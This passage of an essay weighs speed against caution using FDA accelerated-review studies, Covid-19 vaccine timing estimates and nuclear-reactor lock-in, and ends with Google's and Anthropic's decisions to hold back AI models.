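| Total, allowing for rounding | $18 billion | $31 billion |

In both estimates, the gain is about 1.2 percent of the drugs' total value. At a 3 percent discount rate, a lasting lag of about five months would reduce their value by that much, so the law seems to have made these drugs available about five months sooner.

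Philipson and colleagues converted the gain into life-years by dividing it by $100,000, one of the values that economists place on an extra year of life. This gave 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, an estimate that is not based on observing how long patients lived.

They estimated the harm differently, using nine drugs that companies had submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons. The FDA had received reports of 3,252 deaths among people taking these drugs. From the patients' ages and sex, the economists estimated that these people had lost about 56,000 years of life. They called this an extreme upper bound because they assumed that the drugs had caused every death and helped nobody, and that the FDA would never have approved any of them without the law. On these figures, the law gained about three to six times as many life-years as it lost.

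### What the comparison depends on

That ratio depends on the value assigned to a life-year. At $300,000, the other value Philipson and colleagues used, the same dollar gain equals only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years. The loss stays at 56,000 because it comes from counting deaths. At the low estimate, the gain from faster approval barely exceeds the loss.

The upper bound could also be too low. Doctors and patients report only a fraction of the deaths that drugs cause, especially when the cause looks like an ordinary illness. The painkiller Vioxx, one of the nine drugs, raised the risk of heart attacks. It accounts for 1,349 of the reported deaths, but the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The calculation also leaves out about 16,000 reported non-fatal hospitalisations.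 Philipson and colleagues acknowledge that these could outweigh the gains from speed if each were valued highly enough.

Sales are also an uncertain measure of benefit. If a new drug mainly replaces a similar older one, most of its sales bring patients little improvement. Insured patients may use a drug they would not have bought at full price. In both cases, sales exaggerate the gain from earlier access.

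Sales may greatly understate the value of earlier access to the best drugs. In *Cost of Caution*, Sun and Philipson (2010) valued patients' longer lives directly. They estimated that getting combination therapy for HIV one year earlier would have been worth $19 billion to patients, while the company would have made an extra $4 billion. They put the gain to patients from one year's earlier access at $8 billion for a breast cancer drug and $310 million for a lymphoma drug. Sun and Philipson chose all three because they were great successes, so the figures do not apply to a typical drug.

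Drug companies still have strong reasons to hurry. Since 2007 the United States has rewarded companies that develop drugs for neglected tropical diseases with vouchers that cut the review of another drug from the usual ten months to six. According to Duke Today's *In Drug Development, Speed Matters* (2026), the four months saved were worth an average of about $500 million per drug to the manufacturer. Patients may have gained more or less than that. They would have gained much more with the HIV therapy, because they had nothing comparable to take in the meantime.

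### Evidence that haste makes drugs less safe

If faster reviews let through more unsafe drugs, companies should have withdrawn a larger share of drugs after the 1992 law. Philipson and colleagues found that the share was about 2 to 3 percent both before and after it. But withdrawals are so rare that a real increase could easily have gone undetected.

In *Pharmaceutical Policy Change and the Safety of New Drugs* (2002) and *The Risk We Bear* (2008), the economist Mary Olson compared reports of serious adverse reactions, which are much more common than withdrawals, for drugs that the FDA reviewed at different speeds. After adjusting for differences between the drugs, she found more reports of serious reactions to those reviewed faster. The main difficulty is that the FDA gives its fastest reviews to drugs for very sick patients, who are more likely to end up in hospital whatever they take.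 Widely used drugs also produce more reports than rarely used ones. Olson's adjustments reduce these problems but can't account for every difference between the drugs.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues tested whether drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, as they would expect if deadlines made reviewers less careful. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest label warning. Fourteen percent of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3 percent of the others.

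The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings, said that many more were missing from the FDA's own records, and published a correction. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the new figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs and 5 percent of 226, or about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A difference this large is unlikely to be pure chance, but moving a few drugs between the groups would change it noticeably.

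Drugs approved just before their deadlines may also have been difficult cases that reviewers doubted from the start, which could explain both the late decision and the later warning. But the comparison group includes drugs approved after their deadlines, and many of those were presumably difficult too. If the deadlines are to blame, the FDA could keep its average speed and still reduce the harm by giving reviewers more time when they have unanswered questions.

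### Companies that apply late

The United States now gets most new drugs first, and much of the lag in other countries comes from companies applying there later. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays*, a *Health Affairs* study, followed 241 drugs that American or European regulators approved between 2014 and 2018. The median review took 9.2 months in Japan, 9.6 in the United States and 14.1 in the European Union, with Canada and Australia in between. Companies' delays in applying varied much more. The median delay between a company's first application anywhere and its application to the FDA was zero, compared with 18.5 months for Australia. The Australian figure is less certain because submission dates were missing for nearly half the drugs approved there, but estimating the missing dates gave similar results.

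Companies applied sooner in larger markets. They also submitted drugs of moderate or high medical value about six months earlier than the rest. Australia received applications for 87 percent of these more valuable drugs and 54 percent of the others. In every country studied except the United States, a public body compares new drugs with existing treatments, and governments use the results to negotiate prices. A company whose drug adds little may see little reason to apply. The study can't prove this explanation, but its findings suggest that counting missing drugs exaggerates what patients lose, and that a faster regulator would do little for Australians, who wait mainly because companies apply late.

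### A $10 trillion estimate

In 2026 Tomas Philipson returned to the subject in *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA*, a report from the free-market group Unleash Prosperity. The report estimates that bringing drugs to market one year sooner could create more than $10 trillion in economic value, according to Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*. Unleash Prosperity's *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026) gives a range of $10 trillion to $49 trillion for bringing them to market one to six years sooner. Hogberg's *The Trump Administration's Best Healthcare Idea Isn't the One Getting Attention* (2026) quotes a wider range of $4 trillion to $61 trillion.

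The main assumption in Philipson's *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation* (2026) is that medical products are worth about 15 times their price to the people who use them. American net sales were about $676 billion in 2024, which implies a value of about $10.1 trillion.

The multiple of 15 is far higher than the values in his earlier work. In the 2005 study, the combined gain to companies and consumers before patents expired was at most 1.2 times sales. For HIV therapy, one of the great successes of modern medicine, patients' gain from getting access a year earlier was about five times the company's extra profit. Some drugs may well be worth 15 times their price, but it is hard to believe that the average one is, since many new drugs differ little from existing treatments.

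Multiplying a year's sales by 15 also gives the value of everything patients use that year, and most of those products are already on sale. Faster approval can only bring forward future products, so the gain would build up gradually. In the 2005 study, about a decade's worth of new drugs was worth $1.5 trillion to $2.5 trillion. Getting them all a year sooner would have added about 3 percent, or $44 billion to $75 billion in 1992 dollars. Inflation, a much larger market and the benefits to later decades could raise that to a trillion dollars or more, but reaching ten trillion requires something like the multiple of 15.

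Most of the proposed time savings would have to come from clinical trials, because the FDA's review takes a median of only 12 months for standard drugs. Philipson wants to shorten effectiveness trials and leave safety testing unchanged. He argues that effectiveness trials measure the effect on an average patient who does not exist, and that doctors already decide whether an approved drug works for other uses. Patients need to know how well a drug works to choose whether to take it, although they do differ in which risks they will accept.

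Under a draft FDA policy quoted in Unleash Prosperity's *Hooray! FDA to Speed Up New Drugs* (2026), one good late-stage trial plus confirmatory evidence will generally be enough for approval. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. The policy's value therefore depends a great deal on how strong the confirmatory evidence has to be. An estimate that counts only the benefits of earlier access omits the risk of approving more useless drugs.

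### Late approvals and mistaken approvals

Suppose a drug would save 5,000 lives a year and the FDA approves it three years late. The delay causes 15,000 deaths. Approval comes too late for those people, but the toll from the delay does not grow however long the drug stays in use, because new patients survive at the same rate as they would have without the delay.

If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, it can later withdraw the drug and protect future patients, but here too the deaths the drug has already caused are permanent. Being able to withdraw a drug makes early approval less risky, but how much less depends on how quickly someone notices the harm and acts. The table shows the nine withdrawn drugs that Philipson and colleagues studied.

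| Drug and use | Approved | Withdrawn | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib (Vioxx), pain | 1999 | 2004 | 1,349 |
| Cerivastatin, cholesterol | 1997 | 2001 | 883 |
| Troglitazone, diabetes | 1997 | 2000 | 688 |
| Mibefradil, blood pressure | 1997 | 1998 | 129 |
| Bromfenac, pain | 1997 | 1998 | 77 |
| Valdecoxib (Bextra), pain | 2001 | 2005 | 56 |
| Alosetron, irritable bowel | 2000 | 2000 | 46 |
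| Grepafloxacin, infections | 1997 | 1999 | 13 |
| Rapacuronium, muscle relaxation in surgery | 1999 | 2001 | 11 |

The three drugs that stayed on sale for four years or more account for 70 percent of the reported deaths, though this is partly because so many people took them.

Rare side effects are hard to find before approval. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 74 percent chance of including no cases. If a million people take the drug after approval, about 100 will have the reaction. Doctors may recognise an unusual injury quickly, but a heart attack in an elderly patient attracts little attention, which helps explain why Vioxx stayed on sale for five years. Because trials can miss rare reactions, the emergency approval of Covid-19 vaccines came with close monitoring of recipients.

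Drugs sometimes stay on the market even after they are known to cause harm. The British supplier of troglitazone stopped selling it in 1997 because it could cause liver failure, but it remained on the American market until 2000. Withdrawal can also go too far. Alosetron had been withdrawn, but it returned in 2002 with restrictions on its use.

Withdrawal works worst against a drug that is harmless but ineffective. The drug causes no injuries that would alert anyone, and some patients who take it will recover anyway and credit the drug. Once it is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Regulators may then never find out that it doesn't work, while some patients go without a treatment that does.

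## Covid-19 vaccines and the value of a month

The Covid-19 vaccines are the strongest historical case for speed, because a pandemic vaccine can lose much of its value while the virus keeps infecting people it would have protected. Other drugs still help each later year's patients just as much if they are approved late. Even on low estimates, getting the Covid-19 vaccines a month later would have led to tens of thousands more deaths.

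### Eleven months from genetic sequence to vaccination

Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, according to the economist Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021). Moderna had made a first batch for trials by 7 February, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. That month a senior US health official told the Senat that a vaccine would take at least a year to a year and a half. On 8 December, Britain became the first country to give a fully tested vaccine outside a trial, using one made by Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. The FDA authorised that vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

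Companies usually finish one stage of trials before starting the next. In 2020 they overlapped the stages. Moderna, for example, began its large trial while it was still following volunteers from a smaller one. Companies also built factories early. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) explains that firms normally wait for proof that a vaccine works before they install large-scale capacity, which delays mass vaccination by at least six months after approval. Governments shortened this wait by signing contracts in advance and taking on part of the risk that a vaccine would fail. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, had a budget of about $20 billion. By the end of December, manufacturers had distributed at least 14 million doses in the United States.

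The companies still ran large randomised trials. Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000, and half the participants in each trial got a placebo. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people on the placebo and 8 on the vaccine fell ill with Covid-19, so the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases. The trials produced results within months partly because the virus was so widespread. The FDA also asked for about two months of safety data after the final dose.

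Since Moderna had its design in January, testing took up most of the 11 months. With hindsight, an earlier release would have saved many lives, but nobody knew in advance which vaccines would work. CureVac's vaccine used the same basic technology as Pfizer's and Moderna's, but was only 48 percent effective in a trial with about 40,000 participants. The speedup in 2020 came mostly from faster funding and logistics, and much less from faster testing.

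### Why estimates of lives saved differ so much

In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in 185 countries by 8 December 2021. They fitted a model of the epidemic to each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, and then ran the model again without vaccines. When they fitted the model to officially recorded Covid-19 deaths instead, the estimate was 14.4 million.

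Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines saved only 2.5 million lives, although they covered almost four years. For each age group, they multiplied the number of vaccinated people by the share who would otherwise have caught the virus, the share of those who would have died, and the share of deaths that vaccines prevent. For example, 469 million people aged 70 or over lived outside care homes. About 46 percent of them got a vaccine before they had ever caught the virus and before the Omicron variant appeared in November 2021. If 20 percent of this vaccinated group would otherwise have caught the virus by then, 1.8 percent of those infected would have died, and the vaccine prevented 75 percent of those deaths, it saved about 580,000 lives. The published figure for this group is slightly lower,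 at 544,000.

The disagreement is larger than it looks from the totals, because only 1.1 million of the 2.5 million lives fall in the period before Omicron, roughly the year that Watson and colleagues studied. Their estimates for that year are 13 to 18 times as high.

Much of the difference comes from what each team assumed would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that people would have mixed as much as they did in 2021. But countries such as Britain had lifted restrictions because so many people were vaccinated. Removing the vaccines from the model while leaving the restrictions lifted makes the virus spread very widely and kill 31.4 million people in a year. Governments would surely have reacted, and many people would have stayed at home, which the researchers acknowledge they did not allow for. These responses would have saved some of the lives they credit to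 vaccines, and in those cases the benefit of vaccination was that people could go out again.

Ioannidis and colleagues may have erred in the other direction by assuming that only 20 percent of vaccinated people would otherwise have caught the virus before Omicron. At 40 percent, their estimate of lives saved in that period doubles to 2.2 million. They also used lower death rates, and their formula leaves out unvaccinated people who escaped infection because others had been vaccinated. This indirect protection accounts for about a fifth of the lives saved in Watson and colleagues' estimate. Another study, which covered 141 countries and is described in CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*, produced an estimate between the two.

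### What a month's delay would have cost

Dividing each estimate by the number of months gives a rough value for a month. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) tests this more directly, using an extended version of Watson and colleagues' model to simulate vaccination starting 100 days after the virus's sequence was published, 232 days earlier than it actually did.

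| Source | Deaths averted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, using excess deaths | 19.8 million in the first year | 1.65 million |
| Watson and colleagues, using recorded deaths | 14.4 million in the first year | 1.2 million |
| Barnsley and colleagues, restrictions unchanged | 8.3 million more from starting 232 days earlier | 1.1 million |
| Barnsley and colleagues, restrictions lifted sooner | 5.8 million more from starting 232 days earlier | 0.76 million |
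| CIDRAP | 2.4 million in eight months | 0.3 million |
| Ioannidis and colleagues, before Omicron | 1.1 million in about a year | 0.09 million |

The averages are only a rough guide to the effect of a delay. If vaccination proceeds steadily through a year, the average recipient is protected for six months of it. Starting a month late removes one of those six months, or about a sixth of the year's benefit instead of a twelfth. On that reasoning, Ioannidis and colleagues' figures imply a loss of up to 180,000 lives. The same correction would double Watson and colleagues' averages, but Barnsley and colleagues' simulations, which give lower figures, are a better guide because they follow the epidemic over time.

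A reasonable range for the deaths caused by a month's delay is therefore about 0.8 million to 1.7 million using Watson and colleagues' approach, and 90,000 to 180,000 using Ioannidis and colleagues'. The second range excludes the 1.4 million lives that Ioannidis and colleagues think vaccines saved after Omicron appeared, because most people whose first dose came a month late would still have had it by then. Even at 90,000 deaths a month, the six months gained by building factories early saved more than half a million lives.

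### A benefit that shrinks with waiting

A vaccine is most useful to people who have not yet caught the virus, and every month of an epidemic leaves fewer of them. In the standard model of an epidemic, which Libotte, dos Anjos and colleagues (2022), in *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*, adapted for Brazil, the number of new infections each day is

β × S × I / N

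where S is the number of people who can still catch the virus, I is the number who are infectious, N is the population and β measures how easily the virus spreads. Each infection reduces S. Ioannidis and colleagues assume that vaccinating someone who has already had the virus prevents only a fifth as many deaths. Largely for this reason, 82 percent of the lives in their estimate belong to people who got the vaccine before their first infection.

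Suppose that 100 million people have never had a virus, and that it infects 5 percent of those still uninfected each month. It kills 0.5 percent of the people it infects, and nobody catches it twice. A vaccine that prevents 90 percent of deaths would save 450,000 lives if everyone got it immediately. If they got it a year later, it would save 243,000. After five years it would save about 21,000, which is 95 percent fewer than with no delay.

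If a technology provides the same benefit every year, a five-year delay loses only five years of that benefit. Distributing the vaccine faster later can't recover the benefit lost to a delay, because the people who needed it have already been infected.

Speed therefore matters most when a technology can prevent a harm but not undo it, and the harm spreads while people wait. Covid-19 only partly met this condition because people can catch it again and new variants kept appearing. Vaccines still saved lives in 2022 and later, though fewer than they would have saved if the whole world had got them in time.

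The condition also explains why a month mattered much more in some places than in others. In the Brazilian state of Rio de Janeiro, which has about 17 million people, Libotte and colleagues estimate that starting 30 days earlier and vaccinating faster would have prevented about 32,000 deaths. Australia had kept the virus rare until the middle of 2021. *Assessing the impact of Australia’s mass vaccination campaigns* estimates that vaccinating everyone there by the end of July that year would have prevented only about 440 deaths.

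### The economic value of earlier approval

Australia's restrictions kept people uninfected until vaccines arrived, but restrictions are expensive. Mulligan includes such costs in his estimate that a half-year delay in vaccines would have cost the United States about $1 trillion, or roughly $170 billion a month.

He values each death at $2.1 million, about a fifth of the usual American figure, because most of the victims were old or already ill. He adds what people gave up to avoid infection, including work, schooling and medical appointments. He estimates that shutting down all non-essential activity for six months lowers private production by about 25 percent and costs $4.3 trillion. If a vaccine raises production by 5 percent, it avoids about a fifth of that cost, or $0.85 trillion. Halving the number of deaths adds $0.26 trillion, for a total of $1.1 trillion.

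The estimated total loss ranges from $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion, mainly because Mulligan tries values from 3 to 10 percent for the rise in production. He assumes these values rather than measuring them, so the estimate indicates only the likely scale of the loss.

Mulligan attributes the loss to regulation, but most of the wait was for trial results, and the FDA took only three weeks to authorise Pfizer's vaccine after the company applied. He also assumes that late approval delays manufacturing and distribution equally. In 2020 the factories were already running, so companies could build up stocks during the review and ship them as soon as it ended. Those stocks would have made up for part of a short delay in approval, but not for a delay in building the factories.

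### Paying for factories

After vaccines were approved, supply determined how fast most countries could vaccinate people. Early in 2021, Castillo and colleagues estimated that factories able to make 3 billion courses of vaccine a year would be worth $17.4 trillion to the world over two years. They assumed the pandemic was causing $1 trillion of harm a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output. Counting lost output alone halves the value to $8.7 trillion.

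At that capacity, vaccinating 70 percent of the world would take 23 months. Capacity for another billion courses a year would be worth $989 billion if it was ready in April 2021 and $576 billion if it was ready in July. The three-month delay would therefore reduce its value by about 42 percent.

Manufacturers had little reason to spend heavily on such speed. They charged $6 to $40 per course, while each course of extra yearly capacity was worth $576 to $989 to the world. A company that sells a fixed number of courses at a fixed price also earns the same revenue if it builds a small factory and takes longer to fill the order. Earlier supply was worth far more to the public than to the companies, unlike in the race for the telephone patent, where arriving first mainly benefited the winner. Castillo and colleagues therefore recommend that governments pay for factory capacity as well as for doses.

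Rich countries' advance orders also helped determine who waited longest for vaccines. *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* describes how these orders tied up most of the supply. By 8 December 2021, 69 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4 percent in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues estimate that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its population. A country that pays to get existing doses sooner makes others wait longer, whereas paying for another factory can shorten the wait for everyone.

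## Nuclear reactors and the cost of settling early on one design

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which the US Navy first developed for submarines. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) argued that light water dominates largely because of this head start, although other designs may be better for generating electricity. If he is right, the hurry to build reactors in the 1950s and 1960s lowered their long-run value. A reactor lasts for decades and affects what utilities build next, whereas an earlier Covid-19 vaccine did not commit anyone to using it for that long.

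### From submarines to power stations

In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release heat and neutrons, and the neutrons split more atoms. Most designs need something to slow the neutrons and something to carry the heat away. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both, which makes it compact enough for a submarine. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium, which the United States was already making for weapons. Canada chose heavy water, which absorbs fewer neutrons, while Britain and France began with gas-cooled graphite reactors. Both types could run on natural uranium.

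The navy's first nuclear submarine went to sea in January 1955. By then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which controlled American nuclear research, was in a hurry to build a civilian power station. The Soviet Union had connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain was building a larger station that opened in 1956. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a report for the US Department of Energy, write that federal policy was meant to keep the United States competitive in atomic technology as well as to supply cheap power. A light-water reactor was the quickest option because American engineers had the most experience with that design. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, the country's first full civilian station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, used a modified naval reactor. The AEC paid most of the cost of the station, which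 opened in 1957 and could supply a city of 100,000 people.

The AEC also subsidised demonstration plants of several other designs, but largely gave up on them after a second round of failures. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold 14 light-water plants at a fixed price. They lost a lot of money on these "turnkey" plants, but the low prices persuaded other utilities that nuclear power was cheap. In the 12 years after the first private order, utilities ordered another 222 gigawatts of capacity (a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt).

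### How a head start can settle the outcome

Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists because switching has become too costly, even if another choice would have been better. The economist Brian Arthur showed how this can happen when a technology improves with use. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reproduces a numerical example from Arthur's best-known paper on the subject (1989). In the example, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between designs A and B. The table shows what a buyer gains from each.

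| Earlier buyers of the same design | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from design A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Gain from design B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first buyer compares a gain of 10 from A with 4 from B and picks A. This raises the gain from A to 10.1 for the next buyer, while B, still unused, stays at 4. The second buyer has even more reason to choose A, and so does everyone after that. If each buyer's gain depends only on how many earlier buyers chose the same design, 100 buyers of A gain 1,495 in total. They would have gained 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

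Switching becomes more expensive as A's lead grows. At the start, a government could get people to choose B by paying the first buyer 6, the second 5.7, and so on until B is as good as A. That would take 20 buyers and cost 63. After 100 people have bought A, the first buyer of B needs 16, so a small subsidy achieves nothing, and the payments have to continue for 54 buyers at a total cost of about 435.

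Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had earlier modelled two kinds of buyers who prefer different designs and arrive in a random order. If enough buyers of one kind happen to come early, their design improves so much through use that the others choose it too, so chance determines which design takes the whole market. For reactors, the navy acted as a large group of early buyers, and its preference for a compact engine had little to do with what power stations needed. Arthur also found that both designs can survive if the improvements from use eventually run out.

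### Ordering plants before the first ones had run

The first full-scale American plants began operating in 1968 and 1969. By then, according to Gillespie and colleagues, utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts, nearly a third of what they would order by 1975. They had almost no evidence of what a plant would cost to build without a fixed-price contract.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs, which exclude interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries. They examined 48 American reactors that were begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Costs within this group rose from $600–900 per kilowatt to about $1,800–2,500. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites the same study for a cost of nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in plants completed after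 the accident. Construction times grew from 40–60 months for plants completed in the 1960s to 150–200 months by the late 1970s.

In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that leaving out interest hides much of the increase in cost. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over construction and borrows at 8 percent a year, interest adds about 22 percent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 80 percent to one that takes 14.

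Gillespie and colleagues list several likely causes of the delays but cannot say how much each contributed. About half the utilities bought only one reactor, so they had little chance to learn from experience. Manufacturers kept making reactors larger and more complex, and safety rules became stricter. Early ordering probably made all these problems worse. When engineers or regulators discovered a fault, utilities had to correct it at dozens of half-built plants instead of in the plans.

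France also built light-water reactors quickly, but it repeated one design many times. Pielke reports that these plants typically took 65 to 90 months to build and their costs rose only modestly within the series. Koomey and colleagues argue that the official French figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs, so the true increase may have been larger. Even so, France avoided the worst American delays with the same type of reactor. This suggests that building many different plants before learning from the first ones hurt the United States more than choosing light water did.

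### Whether light water was the wrong choice

If the light-water design itself had made nuclear power expensive, costs should not have risen in countries that used other designs. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, reanalysed Lovering and colleagues' data to calculate how much construction costs changed each time the world's total reactor capacity doubled. He split each country's record when costs stopped falling, which was between the late 1960s and the 1970s.

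| Country | Main design in the later period | Cost change per doubling, earlier period | Cost change per doubling, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Light water | −23% | +94% |
| West Germany | Light water | −28% | +82% |
| Japan | Light water | −35% | +56% |
| France | Light water | −34% | +28% |
| South Korea | Light water | – | −33% |
| Canada | Heavy water | −27% | +23% |
| India | Heavy water | −7% | +54% |

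Costs rose in both countries that relied on heavy water, and India's rose faster than France's. South Korea, which built mostly light-water reactors, is the only country where costs fell, though Koomey and colleagues note that nobody has independently audited its figures. The country therefore seems to have mattered more than the type of reactor. The rise in costs is poor evidence that light water was a mistake, but a different design could still have been cheaper in every country.

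Gillespie and colleagues report that light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable in the AEC's experiments and demonstrations. This is the best evidence that the AEC chose well, but the comparison favored light water because the navy had already paid to solve many of its early problems. Later choices aren't conclusive either. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades before choosing light water for its Sizewell B station, but by then light water had benefited from many more years of use around the world.

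Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often lock in an inferior technology. In Arthur's example, choosing B would make 100 buyers better off by 390, while getting it started costs only 63. A company that owned B could pay the early buyers and recover the money from later ones. Buyers who expect a design to become popular may also choose it before it is the best available. Sony's Betamax video recorder was on sale for two years before its rival VHS reached American shops, but VHS could record longer and overtook it within months.

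In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis count a choice as a real market failure only if someone could have known about the better option at the time and arranged a switch. By this standard, light water may have been a reasonable choice even if another design would have turned out better, because nobody in the 1950s knew how the alternatives would perform after decades of development.

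The market argument is weaker for reactors than for video recorders. The navy and the AEC made the most important choices, and Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that economists know less about lock-in outside markets. The owner of a rival reactor would also have had to sell several huge plants at a loss and wait many years to recover the money. General Electric and Westinghouse did sell plants at a loss, but they did so to extend light water's lead.

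### Deaths from coal after nuclear construction slowed

Lang draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He thinks the great loss came after the mid-1970s, when countries slowed their expansion of nuclear power and burned coal instead. In his lower estimate, the world keeps adding 30 gigawatts of reactors a year after 1985, as it did around that time. By 2015 this would have replaced about 69,000 terawatt-hours of coal power, preventing 4.2 million deaths and 69 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. In his higher estimate, construction keeps accelerating as it did from 1960 to 1976, which would have prevented 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of emissions.

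The higher estimate requires about 2,400 gigawatts of reactors by 2015, six times the actual total. Lang extends the cost trend from the first small reactors and the turnkey plants, and calculates that American construction costs would have fallen to $177 per kilowatt, about 5 percent of their actual level. Koomey and colleagues reply that the costs of those plants are a poor guide to the costs of the much larger ones that followed. The early decline may also be overstated, if the recorded costs of turnkey plants reflect prices at which the manufacturers lost money.

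The lower estimate does not depend on such a fall in costs, but it assumes that utilities would have kept building at the peak rate, that every extra reactor would have replaced coal, and that coal power causes 60 deaths per terawatt-hour. An earlier study that Lang cites found that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of emissions between 1971 and 2009. At Lang's figure of a million tonnes per terawatt-hour, that is about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour, which would reduce his lower estimate to about 2 million deaths.

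Lang does not investigate why construction slowed, though he suspects that public fear of nuclear power and the regulations that followed were the root cause. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 percent of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island. If rushed ordering helped drive up costs, some of the deaths Lang counts resulted from going too fast at the beginning. A slower start might then have produced more nuclear power in the long run.

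Suppose the United States had waited five years for evidence from the first full-scale plants. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* puts American nuclear output since 2006 at roughly 800 terawatt-hours a year. If the reactors would otherwise have produced that much for 45 years, the wait would have lost 4,000 terawatt-hours. Generating that electricity from coal would have caused about 116,000 deaths at the lower rate and 240,000 at Lang's. The later reactors could have made up the lost output over the remaining 40 years with 12.5 percent more capacity, but this would not have prevented the earlier deaths.

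An increase of that size seems possible, since American utilities completed less than half the capacity they had ordered. But growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, so utilities that had waited might have ordered fewer reactors. In that case, the early rush left the country with more nuclear power than it would otherwise have had.

### When early deployment can leave a worse outcome

Deploying a technology early can lock in a worse design if the technology improves mainly through use, a neglected rival would eventually have become better, and switching would cost more than any company or government is willing to pay. Even then, waiting helps only if someone uses the time to develop the rival or learn from the first version. Reactors clearly improve with experience, and replacing them is expensive. The weak point in the case against light-water reactors is the lack of proof that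 a better rival existed.

Reactors were also easier to switch than some other technologies. EH.net's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, which becomes more valuable to each railway as more connecting lines adopt it. Electricity is the same whatever reactor produces it, so Canada could keep its own design while the United States used another. A country can replace its reactors at great expense, whereas people might never recover from losing control of AI.

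Nobody could have known in 1963 which reactor would be best 30 years later, but some warning signs were visible. Light water reactors had come from a programme with different needs, manufacturers were selling below cost, and orders were running far ahead of operating experience. In the simulations in Cowan's 1987 thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, the more a technology improved with use, the sooner the market settled on one design and the more likely that design was to be inferior. Rapid improvement in the leading design can therefore be a less obvious warning sign, and a reason to test its rivals sooner.

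The AEC could have paid for longer trials of other reactors while limiting light-water orders to a few full-scale plants. Utilities would have had to wait five or six years from the first turnkey order to see those plants operate, and longer to learn what a plant cost when it wasn't sold at a fixed price.

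## AI models held back by their makers, 2021 to 2026

AI companies have sometimes held back models that already worked, whereas American utilities ordered dozens of nuclear reactors before the first full-scale ones had run. Google withheld its chatbot LaMDA from the public, and Anthropic withheld its first Claude in 2022 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. These delays are the most direct evidence of what an AI developer loses by waiting.

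### Google and LaMDA

Google announced LaMDA, a language model trained on dialogue, in May 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). It had no comparable product on general release when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that Google said that December it was holding back because a chatbot could damage its reputation with answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI chief Jeff Dean told employees that Google had similar technology but ran a greater risk by moving fast because it was much larger than OpenAI, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader.

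Google executives also feared that a chatbot would hurt the company's search advertising business, worth more than $200 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. OpenAI had no search advertising business to lose, so a chatbot was worth more to it than to Google. Neither company's calculation depended much on how useful a chatbot would be to the public.

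ChatGPT's success changed Google's mind within weeks. The company called its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to emergency meetings, and in January 2023 it told employees to speed up work on a competitor. On 6 February it announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. Fortune (2023) reported that selected testers would get it first, and Google opened it to the public in March.

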